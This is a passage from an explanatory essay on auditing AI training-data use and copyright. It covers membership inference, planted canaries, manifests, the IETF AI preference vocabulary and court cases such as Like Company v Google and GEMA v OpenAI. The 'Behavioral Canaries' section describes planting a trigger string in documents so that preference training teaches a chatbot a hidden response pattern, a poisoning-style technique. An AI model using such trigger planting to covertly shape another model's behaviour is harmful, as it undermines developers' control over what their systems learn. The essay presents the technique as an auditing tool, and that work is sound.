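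A developer could also use the test in its own defense. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag unused examples that resemble the training data. If the newspaper's test flagged the bridge article, the developer could show the court that the test also flagged similar reports the developer had never used.

Extracting a long, distinctive passage avoids this problem, but models memorize few texts that thoroughly. An auditor may therefore do better to plant something in the documents beforehand.

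### Planted markers

A canary is a marker that an owner plants in a document in order to look for it later in a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, the auditor ranks the real number against others that the publisher could have drawn, according to how probable the model finds them. If the auditor counts a rank in the top k out of N as a detection, then

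false-positive rate ≤ k/N

If the auditor ranks 1,000 candidate numbers by how strongly the model favors them and counts only a top-ten rank for the owner's number as evidence of use, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. A model that never saw the number is no more likely to favor it than any other candidate, so the auditor doesn't have to train a reference model. The guarantee requires the owner to choose the number at random and to make it useless to readers, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere.

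The newspaper could also give each licensee a copy of its archive containing different numbers. If a model recognized numbers that only the retrieval operator had received, the text must have come from that operator's copy, not the public web. The auditor would have to keep the documents out of the context during the test, since a model can copy any number in its context.

Failing to find a marker proves much less than finding one. The developer's software may have removed the marker during cleaning, or the model may not have learned one it saw only once. A data owner can spread the signal across many places instead of relying on one marker. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a test that compares the average probability of many planted probes with that of matched controls. The result depends on how well the controls match, so this test lacks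 the simple guarantee of the ranking test. Similar methods exist for images, and *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* reports distinguishing between hundreds of planted marks in image classifiers.

### Behavioral Canaries

A random number is of little use if the provider trains on a document only through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the provider collects users' questions, the model's answers and feedback such as ratings. It uses these to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people like, then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This doesn't train the chatbot to predict the document's next token, so the chatbot is unlikely to memorize the document's wording.

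Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) confirmed this in *Behavioral Canaries* by planting random ten-token strings in documents. After reinforcement learning, a test for the strings had an AUC of 0.54 and detected 10% of violations at a 10% false-positive rate, no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues found a similar result for chat data used in another kind of preference training, with an average AUC of 0.50.

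Chen and colleagues at Google therefore planted a behaviour instead of a text. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and uploads documents that contain a rare trigger, such as "[Protocol Marker: X]", where X is a random string. In each question, the auditor instructs the model to insert a distinctive pattern near the start of its answer if the document contains the trigger. The pattern might be a row of emoji, repeated punctuation or a meaningless signature such as "ZXYPRKLMQST". The auditor then rates answers slightly more favourably when the trigger and the pattern appear together. The trigger and the pattern share no tokens, so the model cannot produce the pattern by copying the trigger.

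A provider that trains on the documents should teach its reward model that the pattern is good when the trigger is present, and some of this preference should pass to the chatbot. A provider that trains only on questions, answers and feedback removes the trigger, so the link should not form. To test for it, the auditor takes new documents and measures how much the trigger raises the probability of the pattern m:

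s = average of [log p(m | document with trigger) − log p(m | same document without trigger)]

To evaluate the method, the researchers simulated 100 training runs on answering questions about documents and 100 on summarizing meetings. Half of the simulated providers trained on the documents and half did not. The planted examples made up 1% of the data. The researchers set the threshold so that the test flagged 10% of the honest runs.

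| Task | AUC | Violations detected | 5–95% interval for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.756 | 67% | 33–77% |
| Meeting summaries | 0.762 | 60% | 43–71% |

The interval for question answering is so wide that the true detection rate could be as low as a third. The number of runs is also unclear. The main text gives 50 runs of each kind, but an appendix gives the same result for 30. The figure of 67% fits 20 runs out of 30 better than any whole number out of 50.

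The signal is weak. In question answering, the trigger raised s by about 0.08, which makes the pattern roughly 8% more probable. The preference was much stronger in the reward model, at 0.48, so only about a sixth of it reached the chatbot. Planting the examples did not noticeably affect answer quality. When the planted examples made up 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, the signal almost disappeared.

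An auditor would need to plant about 310 interactions to make up 1% of a training set the size of InstructGPT's (roughly 31,000), and 1,440 for a set of 144,000. Chen and colleagues think that a determined auditor could manage this, but they describe their work as a controlled feasibility study that gives statistical evidence of influence, not proof of misuse. A real provider might filter out the planted examples or dilute them among contradictory ratings, and might not reveal token probabilities. The models in the experiments had only about two billion weights.

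The researchers also set the threshold using honest models they had trained themselves, which an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot could not do. The auditor might be able to borrow the ranking idea from random canaries instead, comparing the planted trigger with others they could have drawn but never used. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Under the test's definition, an honest provider may still train on the model's answers, which can quote or restate the documents. If the newspaper's contract also forbids training on answers, the test would not detect that breach.

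### What a positive result is worth

Even with an accurate detection rate and false-positive rate, the meaning of a positive result depends on how many providers cheat. If a share π of providers cheat, the test detects a share D of them and it flags a share F of honest ones, then the probability that a flagged provider cheated is

D · π / [D · π + F · (1 − π)]

The table applies the question-answering result (D = 67%, F = 10%) to 2,000 imaginary providers.

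| | If 5% cheat | If 50% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating providers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cheating providers flagged | 67 | 670 |
| Honest providers flagged | 190 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged provider cheated | 26% | 87% |
| Chance that an unflagged provider cheated | 1.9% | 27% |

If cheating is rare, about three in four accusations would be false. That error rate might be acceptable for opening an inspection, but not for awarding damages. If the true detection rate were 33%, the chance that a flagged provider had cheated would fall to about 15%.

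Lowering the false-positive rate would help more than catching more cheaters. If D stayed at 67% and F fell to 1%, a flag would be correct 78% of the time even if only 5% of providers cheated. Chen and colleagues report that detection stayed about the same down to that false-positive rate, but they had at most 50 honest runs. That is too few to measure a 1% rate reliably, since one false positive in 50 runs is 2%. Repeating the test on the same chatbot may not help. Some cheating models carried a strong signal and others showed little sign of cheating, so the test would probably miss the same models again.

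### What inside access would add

*Towards algorithm auditing* distinguishes auditors who can only query a model from those who can also see its training data. An auditor with the data can search for the bridge article instead of inferring its presence. To make sure that their test documents were new to OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of released training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 documents that overlapped. Like OLMoTrace, such a search can miss reworded copies.

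They also kept a frozen manifest, a list of the documents to insert and where to insert them, and checked the training data against it before and after the run. A commercial developer could keep a manifest of everything it trains on and calculate a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. If the developer deposited the hash with a third party before training, it could not remove the newspaper's files from the list without detection after a complaint. For a promise about customer documents, the developer could log every training job that read the store of conversations and deposit hashes of the log with a third party.

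A hash shows that nobody has changed the list, but not that the list was complete. An auditor could check completeness by repeating part of the training. Exact repetition is difficult, but an approximate copy may be enough. When Banaei and colleagues used an official model trained on the same data in a different order as their reference, they needed 14 matched pairs instead of 13. For a large commercial model, training even one such reference would be very expensive.

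Inside access would also give auditors stronger signals to measure. The effect on the score of documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in the run was nearly five times as large in the next saved version of the model as at the end of the run. In the *Behavioral Canaries* experiments, an auditor who could test the reward model would have had a signal about six times as strong as the chatbot's.

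Developers have few reasons to offer this access voluntarily. In Imperial College London's *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained*, the researcher Igor Shilov said that companies were increasingly reluctant to share information about their training data. Planted markers would be useful even if the newspaper's contract included a right of inspection. If tests indicated that the model had been trained on a number that appeared only in the operator's copy of the archive, and the manifest listed no file containing it, the newspaper would have evidence that the manifest was incomplete.

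## Where written rules draw the lines

An auditor who finds the bridge article in a developer's manifest still has to know which uses the newspaper refused. A "no AI" notice might or might not cover a search engine that ranks the article, or a chatbot that fetches it to answer a question. Engineers writing web standards and judges applying copyright law have both had to divide these uses into categories, and their categories differ.

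### Naming the uses

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet. Its AI Preferences working group is trying to agree on a short vocabulary that websites can attach to their pages, for example in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may visit on a site. According to Alissa Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), this effort began nearly two years before November 2026.

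A working draft from the IETF group in mid-2025 had five categories: text and data mining, AI training, generative AI training, search, and AI inference. By September, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson) defined AI training as any use of machine learning on data to produce or improve a model. The draft separated training from deployment, in which the trained model reads texts as context. A search engine's ranking system is also a trained model, so under that definition a newspaper that refused AI training would also have refused the training of the ranking system, and might have lost its place in the search results.

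The group tried to settle such disputes at a meeting in Zürich in October 2025. The main account is *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting*, published by Open Future, where Paul Keller, one of the draft's editors, works. Some participants, including AI developers that also run search engines, wanted to define the deployment categories by what the user sees rather than by how a system uses a text. This would distinguish a page of links from a summary that replaces the article. A small team then drafted an "AI output" category for anything the system presents to its clients, and within it a "search" category for results that link to the source and show only verbatim excerpts.

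Participants then pointed out that permission to appear in search results would achieve little without permission to train. A search provider's representative confirmed that ordinary search today relies heavily on training models on the content of the index. The team therefore included the necessary training in each output category, leaving three categories: foundational model training, AI output and search. The participants could not agree on the name "search" and used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

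This compromise, the Zürich proposal, "fell apart under scrutiny", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated digest of a March meeting and not the official minutes. The editors removed the disputed terms on AI output, and the chairs asked for a minimal vocabulary that the group could agree on.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), in its draft of 19 August 2026, defines two categories of use, though the editors warn that neither yet has the group's consensus. "AI Model Training" means using a text to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. "Search" means using a text in an application that mainly selects items and directs users to them. Each search result must link to the original, and excerpts may be used only to help users judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries do not count as search.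 Permission for search includes permission to train models for it, as long as those models and their outputs are used for nothing else.

A site can allow a category, refuse it or leave it unknown. The newspaper could write "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse generative training and allow search, but it could not express several other restrictions publishers want.

| What the newspaper wants | Closest statement in the draft | What the statement leaves open |
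|---|---|---|
| Search, but no generative training | train-ai=n, search=y | Whether a generative model that serves only search may train on the text |
| Retrieval for chatbot answers, but no training | train-ai=n | Retrieval, which belongs to neither category |
| Search, but no summaries | search=y | Summaries, which remain "unknown" and not refused |
| Training, but no memorization | train-ai=y | Memorization |

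The first row is uncertain because the two categories can overlap. Keller and Thomson let search engines translate titles and excerpts, and a translation model generates synthetic text. Refusing AI training would forbid training that model on the article, but allowing search would permit it. Their rule that the most restrictive preference applies doesn't resolve this conflict, because it covers only conflicting statements about the same category.

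These statements signal a preference but do not enforce it. Keller and Thomson write that anyone who receives a preference can choose whether to follow it, although some jurisdictions may attach legal obligations to it. A contract can also override a preference, so the newspaper could use robots.txt to refuse training to everyone and still sell a training licence to one developer.

Some companies have since agreed on a narrower signal outside the vocabulary draft. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal to the IETF under which a site can refuse training for all or part of its pages by addressing ordinary robots.txt rules to the name `__usage_ai-training`. A general ban on all crawlers does not count as a refusal of training, according to *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) from the German trade site KIberblick. In *Making it easier for websites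 to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls its support voluntary and promises to implement the signal in the coming months. Google and Microsoft made similar announcements, but none of the three was honouring the signal at the start of November, according to Sasson's *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026).

The same signal will also have different effects at different companies. Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, an existing control that also covers grounding, Google's name for retrieval in its Gemini chatbot (Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). A newspaper that uses this signal to refuse training would therefore also keep its articles out of the documents Gemini retrieves. Google's control combines training and retrieval, even though they are the easiest pair of uses to separate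 technically.

### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union also concerns retrieval by Gemini. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs free news sites that earn money from advertising. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example, a 2023 article about a singer who hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, its answer described a special pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the dolphins, neither of which was in the article.

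Like Company relied on a right, created by a 2019 EU directive, that lets press publishers control how online services use their publications. This right is separate from copyright in the articles, which Like Company did not sue over. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered an opinion that goes through the system step by step (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

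| Step | Szpunar's view | Part of the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing texts and training on them | This involves reproducing works, which EU law generally permits as text and data mining | No, hypothetical |
| The trained model | He examines it separately, as part of his discussion of the reproductions that training involves | No, hypothetical |
| Retrieving an article | This is an online use of a press publication, and whether the copies need permission depends on the circumstances | Yes |
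| Answering the user | The answer can infringe if it reuses enough of the article's form of expression | Yes |

Szpunar calls the training questions hypothetical because nothing indicates that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a publication. He addresses them anyway to help the Court, but warns that some of his answers are provisional.

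The exception for text and data mining has two limits, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers must have lawful access, so they may not copy from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers. They must also respect a machine-readable refusal, for which Szpunar accepts robots.txt. Even a refusal in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. To check compliance, he refers copyright owners to the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. A summary is a weak check for a local newspaper, because it can be accurate without mentioning every article or site.

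For retrieval and answers, Szpunar distinguishes an article's form of expression from the facts it reports. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would have judges consider whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, and whether the answer recognizably reuses the article's expression to the point where a reader no longer needs the original. If such answers appear systematically, in his view the provider also infringes the publisher's right to make the article available to the public.

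A chatbot could therefore tell users that the harbour bridge will be shut for eleven months. It could not retell the newspaper's report paragraph by paragraph with a few synonyms, because, as Rijo notes, paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful. This boundary concerns the output, so anyone can compare the answer with the article, but a filter that counts matching words could not apply it.

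The unlawful-access test applies earlier, at retrieval. If two chatbots gave the same one-sentence answer about the bridge, but one had got past the newspaper's paywall, Szpunar would treat them differently. Since the answers would be identical, the newspaper would need its server logs to show that the chatbot had got past the paywall.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible when this reuse is inherent in its business model or when it has not taken suitable measures to prevent it. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who make articles freely available implicitly consent to their reuse. However, the example Like Company gave, a summary in which much of the content was made up, probably does not meet his test.

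The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. On 16 November, while the case was still before the Court, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel published a critique of the opinion's economics, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel 2026). He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. If they cannot, a right to refuse may be worth little to the newspaper, however clearly the law defines each use.

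### Does a model contain a copy?

If a model that has memorized a newspaper article contains a copy of it, the newspaper could object to the weights themselves, even if no user ever sees the text. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London seemed to give opposite answers on whether a model contains a copy of what it has memorized.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that memorizing the lyrics in the weights was reproduction under EU law. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, it also held that outputting memorized fragments was both a further reproduction and a communication to the public. The court found that the exception for text and data mining did not cover memorization, because storing the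 lyrics goes beyond analysing them. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

The same court later applied this reasoning to Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited four acts involving six compositions: copying them for training, memorizing them in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs. Although one process causes both training and memorization, the court could treat them as separate acts because only memorization leaves a model from which someone can recover the song.

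The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but she held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store or reproduce Getty's works. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this question.

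The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich case concerned particular lyrics that the model could reproduce, whereas the London judge decided on the basis that the model stored none of the disputed photographs. The courts also applied different laws. The EU's definition of reproduction includes indirect and partial copies "by any means and in any form", while Getty had to show that the imported model was itself a copy. Researchers have extracted a near-exact training photograph from Stable Diffusion, so the London ruling should not be read as establishing that no model can contain a copy. The Munich ruling also does not mean that a model contains everything in its training data.

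Legal scholars disagree on the same question. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve acts of reproduction. The extraction studies suggest that the claim about patterns is right for most texts and wrong for a few. When a model gives every next word of a passage a probability near 1, the patterns it has encoded include the passage itself. At the hearing in the Like Company case, a judge asked Google's lawyer about this risk. According to Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News, the lawyer conceded that statistical systems could not completely rule out reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that the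 model had reproduced the articles in question.

The law professor Mark Lemley and A. Feder Cooper propose a compromise between these positions in *Probabilistic "Copies"* (2026). They argue that whether a model counts as containing a copy of a work should depend on how easily someone can extract the work from it. Courts would then decide work by work, so the weights of Llama 3.1 70B could count as a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

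Judges would have to decide what "easily" means, which is difficult partly because extraction is easier for someone who already has the text. Suppose a model produces the next 50 tokens of the bridge article correctly once in a thousand attempts. The newspaper can run a thousand attempts and find the correct one by comparing them with the article. A reader trying to avoid paying for the article could not tell which of the thousand continuations was correct. The newspaper's test would therefore show that the weights contain the wording, but not that the model could replace the article for readers.

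Another difficulty is deciding whether to test the weights or the product. Only a test of the product would give OpenAI credit for GPT-4.1's refusal to continue *Harry Potter* past the first chapter. The choice matters less for a model whose weights anyone can download and run without the safeguards.

### The argument from shared weights

Szpunar's steps, the Munich court's four acts and the IETF's categories all distinguish uses that take place partly inside one network. A developer might object that such distinctions cannot work. Spelled out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

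1. Ranking, recalling, summarizing and reciting a text all depend on the same weights.
2. When two uses depend on the same weights, nobody can disable one without harming the other.
3. A rule that allows one use and forbids another is enforceable only if someone can disable the forbidden use inside the model.
4. Therefore, rules that distinguish between these uses cannot be enforced.

The claim that all these uses depend on the same weights is roughly true when a single model uses text it was trained on. It does not apply to text the model gets only through retrieval, which an operator can delete from a store. It also does not apply when different models handle different uses, since a company can train its search engine's ranking model and its chatbot separately.

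Goodfire's edit and selective gradient masking each disabled one ability and spared most others, so the claim that nobody can disable one shared use alone goes further than the evidence. Both methods had side effects, however, and neither separated one owner's texts from everyone else's. A developer is probably right at present to say that it cannot disable a finished model's ability to recite one newspaper without doing other harm.

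The argument fails at its third premise, because a rule need not refer to the inside of the model. A photocopier uses the same drum and toner to copy a poem by Keats and a new novel. Copyright law can still forbid copying only the novel, because it applies to what the person copies. In the same way, "do not train on this article" applies to the training stage, and the developer can obey it by leaving out the file. "Do not show users more than one sentence" applies to an output, whatever happens in the weights. The Zürich group took this approach when it defined search by what users see, so that search companies could use any models they liked to produce the results.

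A rule on outputs does not address text memorized in published weights. Breaches can also be hard to find, because most answers appear in private conversations. Suppose a chatbot recites the article in one of every 10,000 conversations about the bridge. If the newspaper tests it with 300 questions, it has about a 3% chance of seeing a recitation, and it would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance. An operator can avoid this problem by checking every answer before sending it, so output rules work best when they require that check.

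### "Train for search only"

The IETF draft allows training as long as the resulting model serves only search. This permission is a direct test of the argument. Search engines benefit from such training because readers and writers use different words. A reader who types "when can I drive across the river again" needs the bridge article, even though the query and the article may share no important words. A model trained on many pages can learn to connect them.

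A search company can obey the restriction by keeping two sets of weights. It trains the ranking model on every page in its index and the chatbot only on pages whose owners allow generative training. The uses are then separable by stage because the models share no weights. If the company wants one model both to rank pages and to write answers, the objection is correct that a gradient step on the bridge article cannot improve the ranking without also changing the chatbot. The rule is still enforceable, but it burdens the company, which must leave the article out, pay for a second model, or find a design that keeps the article's effect in a removable part.

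FlexOlmo's frozen modules suggest such a design. The company could train a module on the restricted pages, use it for ranking and leave it out when the system writes answers. Since the shared weights never change, the chatbot would learn nothing from those pages. But Shi and colleagues tested the modules on subjects and writing, not on search.

Separate weights are not enough if the ranking model's outputs reach the chatbot. A company might use the ranking model's quality scores to choose training data for the chatbot, or train the chatbot to imitate its rankings. Keller and Thomson's condition rules this out because it requires the outputs to serve only search too. The newspaper would be unlikely to detect this from outside, since a slightly different choice of training data would not produce quotations it could find. The newspaper would have to rely on the company's records of which models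 and datasets went into each training run.

The newspaper also cannot allow search and refuse all training, because permission for search in the August draft includes the training that search needs. According to the March summary, members of the group worried about the power imbalance if search engines indexed only sites that consented to AI training. The August draft would partly protect publishers from this, because permission for search does not extend to training chatbots. But the preference is voluntary, and a dominant search engine could still set its own terms.

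### "Train but do not memorize"

A developer told to "train but do not memorize" has no separate step to leave out, and keeping two models would not help. A rule can still apply to the result, as in Munich, where the court looked at whether the model contained the lyrics. Such rules are common where nobody can control every step, as with limits on contamination in food, and they let the producer choose its methods. To comply, a developer could remove duplicates from the training data, train with differential privacy or run extraction tests before release.

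Extraction tests cannot confirm that a developer has complied with a complete ban, so a contract would do better to set a limit that a test can check. The newspaper could choose 1,000 passages that no other site quotes, without telling the developer which, and the contract could require that the model reproduce no more than a set number of them nearly word for word.

The parties would also have to agree on what happens after a failure. An output filter would stop the chatbot from reciting the article, which would address the outputs that the Munich court prohibited in the Suno case but not its separate prohibition on memorization in the model. Under the London judge's approach, a developer could argue that the weights contained nothing to remove, at least until the newspaper extracted its article from them. The same filter could therefore be a full remedy in England but only a partial one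 in Germany.
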